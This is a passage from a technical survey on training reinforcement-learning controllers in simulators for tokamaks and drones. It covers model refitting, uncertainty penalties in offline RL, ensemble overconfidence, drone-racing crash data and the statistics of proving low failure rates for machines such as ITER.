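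| Who is flying | Time in steep descent | Model error | Predicted cost per step | True cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1% | 1% | 0.998 | 1.04 |
| Policy trained in the first model | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Policy trained after refitting | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first policy descends as often as it can, which is half the time because it has to climb again between descents. In the model it performs 10% better than the pilot, but in the air its cost is almost three times the pilot's. The first two rows use the same model, but its error rises from 1% to 50% because the policy spends its time where the model is wrong.

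Training led the policy there because the model underestimated the cost of the descent. If the model had overestimated that cost, the policy would have avoided the descent, and the only possible harm would have been missing a better way to fly.

Now the engineers add the policy's flights to an equal amount of data from the pilot. The descent makes up 25.5% of the combined data, and the old model is wrong on all of the descent data. Any reasonable fitting method will correct such a large error if the model can represent what happens in the descent. The new model predicts a cost of 5, and the next policy avoids the descent. The engineers don't have to specify a region or choose a penalty, which they would have to do if the simulator had no equation for the failure.

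### The guarantee for repeated refitting

Ross and Bagnell put a ceiling on the cost of a policy $\hat\pi$ trained in a model that engineers fit only once. For any other policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{train}}+\frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,K\,\epsilon_{\text{model}}$$

where $J$ is the expected total discounted cost on the real machine. The term $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the amount by which $\pi'$ beats $\hat\pi$ in the model, which is small if training worked well. The term $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average error on the training data, and

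$$K=\frac{\gamma\,(C_{\max}-C_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

depends on the discount factor and the range of costs per step.

The factor $c(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the training data. In the example, $c(\hat\pi)$ is 50% divided by 1%, or 50. If the policy visits a pair that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Engineers can't calculate $c(\hat\pi)$ before training because they don't yet know $\hat\pi$. The bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the policy is as bad as the bound allows.

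Collecting data evenly from every state would keep the ratio finite, but it requires a machine that engineers can safely put into any state, and the ratio still grows with the number of states. Avoiding a region also limits the ratio. If a penalty kept the policy from spending more than 2% of its time in the steep descent, the model's error along its flights would be at most 2%, even without new data. However, the policy could not use the descent even if it proved useful.

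Ross and Bagnell remove $c(\hat\pi)$ from the bound by collecting data from the policies themselves. They adapted a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy in the current model.
2. Collect new samples on the machine, half from this policy and half from a fixed source, such as an expert's flights.
3. Add them to all the earlier samples and refit the model.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then keep the best policy found.

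The best policy in the sequence now satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\bar\epsilon_{\text{train}}+c(\pi')\,K\,(\epsilon_{\text{class}}+\epsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

where $\bar\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the average training shortfall over the rounds. The term $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the lowest average error that any model of the chosen type could achieve on all the data. The term $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the extra error that arises because the engineers choose each model before they see the next round of data. With a suitable fitting method it shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The factor $c(\pi')$ remains, so the method can't promise to match a policy that flies where the fixed source hardly ever goes.

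The result assumes that the cost function is correct, that training finds nearly the best policy in each model, and that some model of the chosen type fits the combined data well. If no model fits, the guarantee fails, but the engineers can see the poor fit and choose a better type of model. With a fixed dataset, they may get no such warning, because a model can fit the data well and still produce a bad policy.

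The bound is too loose to be useful numerically. With costs between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ is 9,900, so a model error of 1% allows a loss of 99 points when the total cost cannot exceed 100. The result is useful mainly for the terms that appear in it. It shows that repeated deployment is enough to correct harmful model errors under these assumptions, but not that deployment is necessary, since a fixed dataset that covered the descent well would also have worked. Because the guarantee covers only the best policy in the sequence, or the average over all of them, any single policy along the way may crash.

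### A simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a helicopter simulator from Abbeel and Ng's work, in place of a real helicopter. The simulator has 21 state variables and four controls. The task was either to hover in strong random disturbances or to fly a "nose-in funnel", four circles with the nose always pointing at the centre. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

For hovering, each method collected 100 samples per round, for 50 rounds (5,000 samples) when the controls responded at once and 100 rounds (10,000 samples) when they responded one step late. The funnel took 500 samples per round for 100 rounds, or 50,000 in all. Training flights for the hover ended if the helicopter strayed too far from the target, on the grounds that somebody would have had to rescue a real helicopter at that point.

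The experiments compared DAgger with fitting a model only to data from a fixed source. The source was an expert controller, the same controller with random noise added to its commands, or random states close to the desired flight path. DAgger did better with every source in all three experiments. In each hovering test, the fixed-data method produced a good policy with only one of the three sources, while DAgger eventually did so with all of them. DAgger succeeded even with the delayed controls, which the linear model could not represent.

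In the hovering tests, DAgger also beat the expert, even though the expert's commands came from the simulator's true equations. Engineers had simplified those equations around a perfect hover, and disturbances kept pushing the helicopter away from it. DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter actually visited.

Abbeel and Ng's original method improved at first and then levelled off. It uses the expert only in the first round, so after 50 equal rounds the expert's flights make up 2% of the data, and the fitting method can lose accuracy on those flights to fit the rest better. Ross and Bagnell attribute the plateau to the lack of further expert data. Flying only the policy that looks best therefore seems to be enough when the model can become exactly right, but not when it can only approximate the aircraft.

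### Neuroflight and the choice of reward

On a small racing quadrotor, the problem seems to have been the reward, which all this theory takes as given, rather than the model. Neuroflight, a system from Boston University, replaces the conventional controller that turns a pilot's roll, pitch and yaw commands into commands for the four motors. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one of the dozens of policies the Neuroflight team trained in simulation was controllable on the real drone. The team had to find usable policies by trial and error in basic flight tests.

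Mysore and colleagues developed a successor called RE+AL and compared it with that one policy and with a tuned PID controller:

| Controller | Tracking error in simulation (degrees per second) | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current drawn in flight (amperes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight, best policy | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| RE+AL, average of several policies | 6.75 | 4.20 | 5.86 |

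The Neuroflight policy changed its motor commands so rapidly that the motors overheated and the team had to cut its test flights short, although the same reward had produced smooth commands in simulation. The problem was visible in the current but hardly noticeable in the tracking errors.

Mysore and colleagues suspect that the root cause was a reward tuned too closely to the simulator. That reward was the sum of five terms of very different sizes. Under its formulas, asking a motor for 0.01% more than full power brought a penalty of 100,000 points, while the penalty for an abrupt change between permitted commands could not exceed 100. The new reward uses three scores between 0 and 1, for accurate tracking, smooth commands and moderate thrust, and combines them with a geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55, so a poor score lowers the result less than it would with the SmoothMax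 settings used on DIII-D.

Every policy they trained with the new method could fly the drone. But they had also given the policy more inputs, including its own last command, and made the training commands vary smoothly instead of in sudden steps. The reward is plausibly the main cause, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes. They also stopped training early, because policies trained for longer did better in simulation but often worse on the drone, much like the tight-reward policy on TCV.

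Neuroflight's failed flights led to better policies because engineers rethought the training, not because they refitted the model. The successor kept the earlier team's improved simulator and added few new numbers from real flight. One was the thrust needed to hover, which the team measured under the PID controller as 34% of the maximum. Refitting the simulator to flight data might also have worked. If the simulated drone had oscillated like the real one, training would at least have penalised the oscillations.

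### Quadrotors that retrain within seconds

*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025), from a robotics group at the University of Zurich, cuts the deployment cycle from hours or days to seconds by running the whole loop while the drone is in the air. The method starts with a simple physical model and trains a small neural network to predict the difference between the model's accelerations and the measured ones. It refits this correction every three seconds and updates the policy every five. In simulation, under a strong constant push unseen in training, the hovering error was 1.23 metres without updates and 0.11 metres with them. A policy trained with domain randomisation over a narrower range of pushes crashed when it had to follow a path under the same push. On real drones, two or three updates were enough to compensate for extra weight and the wind from a fan.

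Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, used a similar loop to make a drone fly faster. Over about 100 seconds of flight, its top speed on a back-and-forth course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. The program adjusts the duration $\alpha$ of the planned path, relative to the original plan, to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha+\lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_k\Psi(E_k-E_{\text{limit}})$$

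where $E_k$ is the predicted tracking error at step $k$ and $\Psi$ is a smooth penalty that is close to zero below the limit and rises steadily above it. While the predicted error is small, the first term makes the drone speed up. When the error approaches the limit, the second term holds it back.

This works like an avoided region that shrinks. At first the drone has to avoid high speeds because the model, and therefore the policy, is inaccurate there. Each update improves both, so the drone can fly a little faster. In a simulated wind, a drone without the learned correction could not get past 4.7 metres per second, while one with it reached 6.8. These deployment cycles relaxed a restriction, whereas most of those described so far added restrictions after something went wrong.

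Ren and colleagues also guard against the kind of error in the steep-descent example by starting each simulated run from a state the drone has just been in and keeping the run short. This gives the policy little opportunity to exploit errors that build up far from the data. They acknowledge that, because of this caution, the model learns only from stable flight and so remains poor near the limits of what the drone can do. They do not report the number of crashes.

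Pan and colleagues describe a related difficulty in which the policy determines what data the model learns from and the model determines the next policy, so a bias in one can persist in the other. Their program also keeps only the last two to five seconds of flight, whereas DAgger keeps all the data. In the steep-descent example, once a policy has learned to avoid the descent, new flights contain no examples of it. A model trained only on recent data may then stop predicting the bad outcome, and the policy may return to the descent.

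Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, keep a growing store of flight data instead. Their network infers current conditions, such as wind direction, from the most recent moments of flight, and the policy adjusts to them. When a familiar wind returned, the drone recovered in about one second, compared with five for a method that had to refit its model. Repeated rounds of flying and retraining cut the tracking error under changing wind from about 41 to 9 centimetres. With a cut propeller, which engineers would be unlikely to include in the simulator, the error fell from 52 to 24 centimetres in two rounds and eventually to 12.

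### Crashes on the race track

Drone racing provides data on how often learned controllers crash. A team from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions in the knockout races. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's policies, which were trained in simulation and flew at up to 28 metres per second. The most reliable policy completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of its mishaps came from development or hardware problems. The faster policy that won the time trial completed five of seven flights.

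Both of that policy's crashes happened because the drone's accelerometer reached its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Thrust alone produced only seven times the acceleration of gravity, but vibration and noise pushed the readings to the limit in the sharpest manoeuvres. The readings then became badly wrong, and the drone lost track of its position. Flying revealed this problem region, where a calculation based on thrust would have shown a comfortable margin.

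The team changed the program that estimates the drone's position, rather than penalising such manoeuvres and training a slower policy. The program now uses accelerations predicted by a physical model whenever the sensor readings become implausible. The same policy completed two of four flights before the change and all three after it. These counts alone are weak evidence, because both crashes would have fallen among the first four flights 29% of the time even if the change had made no difference. Better evidence is that the corrected program, when run on the recorded data from a crash, tracked the drone all the way into the gate it hit.

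The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it did not model errors in the drone's vision. Those errors also changed during the competition, since an impact or a repair could shift the flexible camera mount. After each crash or repair, the team flew a lap with one of its safer policies and used the images to recalculate the camera angles, but did not change the policy.

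Some crashes can be predicted without a flight. *SkyDreamer* (2025) reports five successes in six flights with another racing policy. The drone that crashed had camera angles outside the range used in training, and a calibration had measured those angles before the flight.

Successful flights can also leave an error undiscovered. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft whose simulator contained a faulty term that worked against the aircraft in turns. The researchers found the fault only after the policy had intercepted its virtual targets in real flight. They kept the policy to keep their experiments comparable and because changing the training usually meant starting again, which took several hours. In Abbeel and Ng's method, too, the engineers stop as soon as the policy flies well enough, even if the model still has errors.

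Engineers can also deliberately collect data from a dangerous region before any policy flies there. *REFLEX* (2026) trained a policy to recover a soft-framed quadrotor after it hit an obstacle. The researchers staged real collisions under controlled conditions and recorded the drone's position, tilt and speed between 30 and 300 milliseconds after each impact. Simulated episodes then started from these states, so the policy could practise recovering without a model of the impact. Like the fixed source in DAgger, the recordings cover states that a policy in normal flight would seldom reach.

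## Can the regions be found before deployment?

Engineers can find unstable or poorly modelled regions without repeatedly training and deploying a policy. The staged quadrotor collisions are one example. Engineers can also test components, compare simulators, search a simulator for failures, or use old data to work out where a model is unreliable.

### Engineering knowledge and component tests

Some regions can be identified from a machine's documentation. Engineers must have known TCV's coil ratings and its limit on the edge safety factor long before anyone trained a policy to control it.

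Testing a component by itself can reveal faults that the documentation leaves out. A technician could find out when one of TCV's power supplies sticks by connecting it to a coil, slowly varying the current through zero at several voltages, and recording when the supply stops responding. The test could be run without a plasma or a policy, and it would give the engineers measured limits for their penalty.

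Such tests work best when a fault depends on a single device. They can miss a fault that arises from several devices together, or from a pattern of commands that nobody thought to try. A bench test of the accelerometer on the Delft racing drone would have confirmed the sensor's limit, but it would not have shown how hard the airframe shakes the sensor in a sharp turn.

### Comparing simulators

Engineers can find gaps in a fast simulator by training the policy in it, running the policy in a more detailed simulator, and looking for states where the two simulators' predictions differ. On EXL-50U, a policy trained on a rigid plasma model chose coil currents that may reduce vertical stability. A more detailed simulator, such as one that recalculates the plasma's shape, could have estimated this effect before the discharge.

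However, physics-based plasma simulators are much slower than those common in reinforcement learning, and adapting one to a particular tokamak can take a lot of work (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*).

A comparison also can't reveal an effect that both simulators omit, as the X-point error in DIII-D discharge 205576 showed.

### Searching a simulator for hard conditions

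Engineers can also make better use of a single simulator. Domain randomisation usually aims for the best average result, so a policy can score well and still fail in rare conditions. If 1% of simulated drives take place on ice, a policy that crashes in all of them can still succeed in 99% of drives. Training for the worst condition gives no basis for choosing between policies if the simulated conditions include a storm in which no driver could stop in time, because every policy then has the same worst result.

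*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains a policy while estimating which conditions are *feasible*, meaning that some policy can stay safe in them. The simulated dynamics are deterministic, so one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a crash doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because a better policy might have stayed safe.

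Their classifier therefore learns from a mix of the current policy's results and a record of every condition in which some policy has stayed safe. Suppose 90% of the examples of one condition come from the safe record, and the current policy crashes in all the others. The ideal classifier then gives that condition a score of 0.9. An impossible condition never enters the safe record, so its score is 0.

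Training then concentrates on conditions that the classifier has not yet labelled feasible, and on feasible ones that the current policy handles badly. In one task, a simulated hopping robot could fall through a small gap between two platforms. At one stage, a third of the training episodes started around the gap, and the policy eventually learned to recover there. Across the test tasks, the method's policies covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than those of the best existing method.

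This helps engineers decide which conditions the controller should avoid. If a better policy can handle a condition, avoiding it would limit the machine's performance unnecessarily. If long training hasn't produced a policy that handles the condition safely, it is a candidate for avoidance, though a safe policy may still exist.

So and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and note that random dynamics would complicate it. One safe discharge of a real plasma does not guarantee that the next will be safe. The search is also limited to conditions that the simulator can represent. TCV's simulator cannot represent a stuck power supply, for example, so searching it could not have found that fault.

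### MOReL: treating unfamiliar states as failures

An uncertainty penalty can mark a region even if nobody knows what happens there. Engineers use it mainly in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the policy learns from a fixed dataset. Ross and Bagnell showed how badly a policy can do if it exploits a model in states that the dataset hardly covers, and in 2020 two groups proposed penalising those states.

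Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. A combination is known if the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are guaranteed to be within a distance $\alpha$ of the true ones. Nobody can check this directly, because the true probabilities are what the model is trying to estimate. In practice, they train four neural networks on the same archive, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, and calculate the largest disagreement between any two:

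$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

Here $f_i(s,a)$ is the next state that network $i$ predicts after action $a$ in state $s$. The networks all fit the same examples, so their predictions are similar where data are plentiful. The predictions tend to differ where data are missing, because the networks had different starting points. A combination of state and action counts as unknown if the disagreement exceeds a threshold that the engineers choose.

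Suppose four networks predict a plasma's normalised pressure after a change in heating. If they predict 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.02, the disagreement is 0.03. If they predict 2.0, 2.6, 1.5 and 2.2, the disagreement is 1.1. A threshold of 0.1 would mark only the second case as unknown.

When the policy takes an unknown action in training, the simulation moves permanently to an artificial state called HALT, and the policy receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every later step. This works like the termination penalties on TCV, except that the archive determines where it applies. If ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1, with $\kappa=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the later steps in HALT give a discounted return of −99. This is the lowest return that ordinary rewards could give over the same steps, so a policy can't gain by halting to escape negative rewards.

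Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's score in this pessimistic model can exceed its real score by only a limited amount. If the model has the right starting states, the limit is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of a reward. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the real score is at most about 2 points worse than predicted, on a scale from −100 to 100. The guarantee assumes that the method identifies unknown combinations correctly, which a threshold on disagreement cannot ensure.

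In tests on simulated walking robots, policies trained without the safeguard often improved at first and then got worse after a few hundred training steps, which suggests that they had begun to exploit the model. Policies trained with the safeguard improved almost steadily.

### MOPO: charging for uncertainty at each step

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the sudden halt with a charge that depends on the uncertainty:

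$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. The policy can cross an uncertain region and return, but it incurs a penalty for each step inside, much as the TCV policy did for each step with a coil current near zero.

The justification starts from the difference between a policy's score in the model and its real score. This difference is a sum of one-step prediction errors, each weighted by its effect on future reward. If $u$ is never smaller than the true one-step error, and rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size, then

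$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

is large enough for the charges to cover the whole difference. The penalised score in the model is then a lower bound on the real score, so a policy that does well under the penalty must also do well on the machine.

In theory, with $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 0.01 brings a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward for a step. Yu and colleagues instead tune $\lambda$ by experiment, because their practical estimate of $u$ may be too high or too low.

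Each network predicts an average next state and a standard deviation around it. The estimate $u$ is the largest of these standard deviations, not the disagreement between networks. The paper acknowledges that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. The estimate can also penalise a well-explored region because the outcomes there are random.

A policy trained with the penalty can still go beyond what earlier policies did. In one test, the archive contained runs by a simulated cheetah that had learned to move forward, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 on the new task, and MOPO's policy averaged 4,017.

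More recently, in *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used a similar penalty to train a walking policy for a four-legged robot entirely from recorded data. They measured uncertainty as the variance between the predictions of five ensemble members. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the learned model but failed badly outside it, and some could not walk at all. At 2 or above, the policies were too cautious. A suitable value in between worked, and the researchers report a successful deployment on the real robot.

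High reward in the learned model would have been a poor guide to the right $\lambda$, since the penalties that were too small also produced high reward. Engineers need evidence from outside the model to choose $\lambda$, whether from a trusted simulator, held-out data, or the real machine.

### When the models agree and are all wrong

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Write the prediction of model $i$ as

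$$f_i=f^*+b+e_i$$

where $f^*$ is the true outcome, $b$ is the shared error and $e_i$ is the model's own error. The difference between two models is

$$f_i-f_j=e_i-e_j$$

An error that all the networks share cancels when their predictions are compared, however large it is. In the pressure example, the four networks that predicted about 2.0 disagreed by only 0.03. If the real plasma disrupted and its pressure fell to zero, all four would be wrong by about 2.

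A shared error can come from missing inputs. The tearing predictor on DIII-D had no direct information about one instability that triggered tearing, and several predictors trained on the same inputs could easily have agreed with it. A shared error can also come from a type of model that is too limited. *Biased Dreams* (2026) notes that treating agreement as a sign of accuracy assumes the models have enough capacity to represent what happens. In an experiment on artificial data, *Position* (2025) found that an ensemble with a systematic error underestimated its uncertainty and attributed part of the error to random noise.

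Training longer does not necessarily help, because the networks can all settle on the same guess. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the disagreement between networks shrinks to zero as training continues, even where the data do not determine the right answer.

Such estimates can be far from the real error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared a published robot model, whose ensemble members share part of their network, with independently trained networks. Even the independent networks underestimated their error by a factor of 5.2 when they predicted 100 steps ahead. A range that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it only 15% of the time. The published ensemble was about twice as overconfident as the independent networks.

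*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examined whether larger disagreement between models goes with larger error. The correlation was 0.678 near the states that a task policy visits, but 0.027 with data from random behaviour, which is too weak to be useful. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close a state is to the training data improved the ranking of errors. The closeness measure can flag an unfamiliar state even when the models agree about it, but it won't help if the missing effect occurs in states that look familiar.

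### RL4F: comparing fusion controllers without a tokamak

Bao and colleagues developed RL4F, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning on fusion control problems. It replaces the machine with a *reference model*, the ensemble of 25 networks on which the DIII-D rotation policy had been trained. They created a synthetic archive by starting this model from real plasma states and replaying the actuator commands from 5,882 real discharges. They then used twelve methods to train policies on most of the archive, and tested the policies on the reference model in 300 discharges.

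The paper describes four tasks, each of which is to make one plasma profile follow a target. The benchmark now has six tasks, and NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference, has accepted it, according to *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 新浪科技. The table gives the average errors of three methods on the original four tasks. Units differ between columns, and lower is better.

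| Method | Rotation | Density | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, without an uncertainty penalty | 9.36 | 0.733 | 0.240 | 6,333 |
| MOPO | 8.66 | 0.727 | 0.193 | 5,199 |
| MOBILE, with a different uncertainty penalty | 26.86 | 1.184 | 0.408 | 6,855 |

MOPO did better than PPO on all four tasks, by about 20% on temperature and pressure and by less than 1% on density. MOBILE did worse than PPO on all of them. RAMBO was best on rotation, but its density error was more than twice that of the best method.

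Sonker and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for rotation, with MOPO far behind PPO and MOBILE close to it. The design of the tests may explain why MOPO did better in RL4F. The earlier comparison tested PPO on the same networks it was trained on, so caution could only hurt a policy's performance. In RL4F, each model-based method fits its own networks to the archive and is then tested on the reference model, so errors in those networks matter. But this does not explain why MOBILE did so much worse. The earlier comparison also used only three discharges.

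RL4F is useful for choosing between training methods, but it can't reveal a danger that is missing from the reference model. Its archive covers only the main phase of each discharge and excludes outliers, and its scores measure how closely a policy tracks its target, not whether a real plasma would survive. The tests also use the average prediction of the 25 networks, which can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. If 24 networks predict a normalised pressure of 2 and one predicts a collapse to zero, the average is 1.92, which looks like a small dip.

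### How many deployments learning needs

A fixed archive also limits how good a policy can become. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can match the best policy if that policy visits states missing from the archive. In their experiments, which fit this result, MOReL scored 6,028 on one simulated robot with data from a partly trained policy, but 2,698 with the same amount of data from an untrained one. The proof concerns missed performance, not hidden danger. An uncertainty penalty steers the policy away from an unfamiliar region whether it is harmful or rewarding, and engineers need new data to tell which it is.

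Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many deployments, or rounds of data collection, a learner may need if it starts with no model. In each deployment, the learner collects a large batch of $N$ episodes, each $H$ steps long, and can't revise its policy until the batch is complete. They assume that the next-state probabilities and the rewards are linear functions of $d$ features that the learner can observe.

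If the learner can deploy only one deterministic policy at a time, the number of deployments it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to $dH$. If it can randomise, for example by running a mixture of policies, it still needs a number on the order of

$$\frac{H}{\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil}$$

Huang and colleagues also give methods that nearly achieve these minimums.

A combination lock illustrates why large batches don't remove the need for repeated deployment. Suppose the lock has a 100-digit code and ends each attempt at the first wrong digit. A batch of a million attempts can try every six-digit beginning, which reveals about six digits. To learn the next six, the learner has to start a new batch in which each attempt begins with the first six. Opening the lock takes about 17 batches, and making each batch ten times larger reveals only about one more digit per batch.

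The result does not directly apply to a machine with a good simulator. A learner with an exact simulator could train without any deployment, and the proof does not cover a learner that starts with a partly correct simulator. The result also concerns the hardest problem in a broad class and requires a nearly optimal policy, while engineers may be satisfied with a policy that is safe and accurate enough.

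Huang and colleagues note that the minimum number of deployments could also fall if episodes started from states throughout the problem, or if every state were reachable within a few steps. Tokamak engineers can partly arrange such starts by letting a conventional controller bring the plasma to a chosen stage before the policy takes over. This is like starting an attempt on the lock at the fiftieth digit.

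Even with a good simulator, one unknown effect can hide another. If a fault ends every discharge early, engineers learn nothing about problems that would have occurred later. The number of deployment cycles needed may then depend on how many unknown effects occur in sequence rather than on the number of control steps. The TCV shutdown experiments loosely fit this pattern. After one software fault was repaired, a vertical displacement event occurred, and then a second software fault appeared.

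### Known, uncertain and undiscovered regions

The evidence supports dividing regions by what engineers can know before they deploy a policy.

| Knowledge before deployment | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the region and why to avoid it | Coil currents above their maximum on TCV | The limit comes from the hardware |
| Engineers can tell that their predictions are unreliable there | High-performance shutdowns at 170 kA on TCV | The archive had no such shutdowns at that current |
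| Nothing available has flagged the region | Sharp turns that overload a racing drone's accelerometer | A calculation from thrust showed a comfortable margin |

An uncertain region may turn out to be safe. Both of the 170-kiloampere shutdowns ended below the target current, so a strict uncertainty penalty would have ruled out a plasma that TCV could handle. A region can also move from one group to another, as tearing on DIII-D did once engineers had trained a predictor on past discharges.

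At most, some of the undiscovered regions can be found only through deployment. A team may discover a region during deployment that a simpler test would have revealed. The drone team, for example, might have found its accelerometer problem by measuring vibration on a slower flight. Experience with the machine also doesn't have to come from a learned policy, since conventional controllers produced many of the tearing examples on DIII-D.

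For deployment to be the only way to find a region, the effect behind it would have to be missing from every available simulator and from past data, be undetectable in any practical component test, and appear only when a learned policy ran the machine. Such regions may well exist, but none of the fusion or drone experiments clearly establishes all of these conditions.

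## Safety-critical machines that cannot afford failed trials

The TCV tokamak lost several plasmas while Wang and colleagues were improving its shutdowns, and the experiments continued. On a much larger tokamak, one lost plasma can damage the machine. If some dangerous regions can be found only when a learned policy is in control, the operators of such a tokamak have to find them with very few failures or limit the harm from early failures.

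### What one disruption can do to ITER

A disruption has two phases: the *thermal quench*, in which the plasma loses its heat, and the *current quench*, in which its current collapses. According to *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2023), an ITER plasma can hold up to 350 megajoules of heat and 1,300 megajoules of magnetic energy, and an unmitigated disruption can deposit a significant fraction of both on the surfaces facing the plasma. The two unoptimised TCV shutdowns that disrupted had about 4 kilojoules of heat left. ITER's 350 megajoules is nearly 90,000 times as much, while its wall is only tens of times larger than TCV's.

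The collapsing current also creates an electric field that can accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light. In ITER, these *runaway electrons* could form a beam of up to 10 million amperes, which can melt a small area of the wall and damage the cooling channels behind it. *The interaction of the ITER first wall with magnetic perturbations* (2020) cites an estimate that a runaway current of 300,000 amperes would be enough to melt the wall if it struck one spot, or 1.9 million amperes if it spread out. That estimate predates ITER's switch from beryllium to tungsten for the wall.

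The same paper gives a rule of thumb that, in hydrogen plasmas, each fall of one million amperes in the plasma current multiplies the runaway electrons by about ten. A 150-kiloampere plasma on TCV could therefore multiply them by only 1.4. ITER will run at 15 million amperes, enough for many tenfold increases before the runaways carry most of the remaining current and the growth stops, so trials on TCV can't reproduce this danger on a small scale.

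ITER has a disruption budget, described in *Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016), rather than a single official number of disruptions it can survive. Each disruption uses up a share that depends on its loads, and the total depends on metal fatigue, electromagnetic forces, surface erosion and how often mitigation works. Mitigated disruptions also use some of the budget, because the flash of radiation that spreads their energy erodes the wall. For operation at high current, Lehnen's targets are that about 1% of pulses may disrupt and that mitigation should work for about 95% of thermal quenches and 99% of current quenches. Together, these targets allow an unmitigated thermal quench in about one pulse out of 2,000 and an unmitigated current quench in about one out of 10,000.

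For comparison, *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a disruption rate of 3–4% for routine pulses at JET, and higher rates under demanding conditions. The ITER targets are ten years old and may change. *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities* (Loarte, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) still lists experiments needed on other tokamaks before ITER can set its disruption budget, including measurements of which unmitigated disruptions melt a metal wall.

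Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) describes a gradual start for SPARC but gives no comparable limit. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, calls the first plasma "a kind of training wheels mode" and says more powerful pulses will follow.

### What a run of clean pulses can prove

Suppose a policy completes $N$ trials without a failure, and each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

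$$(1-p)^N=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works for large $N$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at one trial every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1 hour |
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 31 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 312 days |

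The last four optimised shutdowns on TCV all ended below the target current, but four successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

The 312 days in the bottom row assume running day and night, with no breaks for maintenance or other experiments. At TCV's usual pace, the test would take almost five years. ITER's plan for its first phase with deuterium and tritium, the fuels for a power plant, includes operation at one pulse every 30 minutes. At that rate, the test would take 625 days without a pause. A single failure during the test would raise the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 47,000.

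Shorter tests can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 pulses has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300. This calculation assumes that the trials represent future operation, so 300 repeats of one easy plasma provide little evidence about faults in a difficult one.

Software that protects lives must meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates it requires. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule above requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one test unit or 340 years on a thousand.

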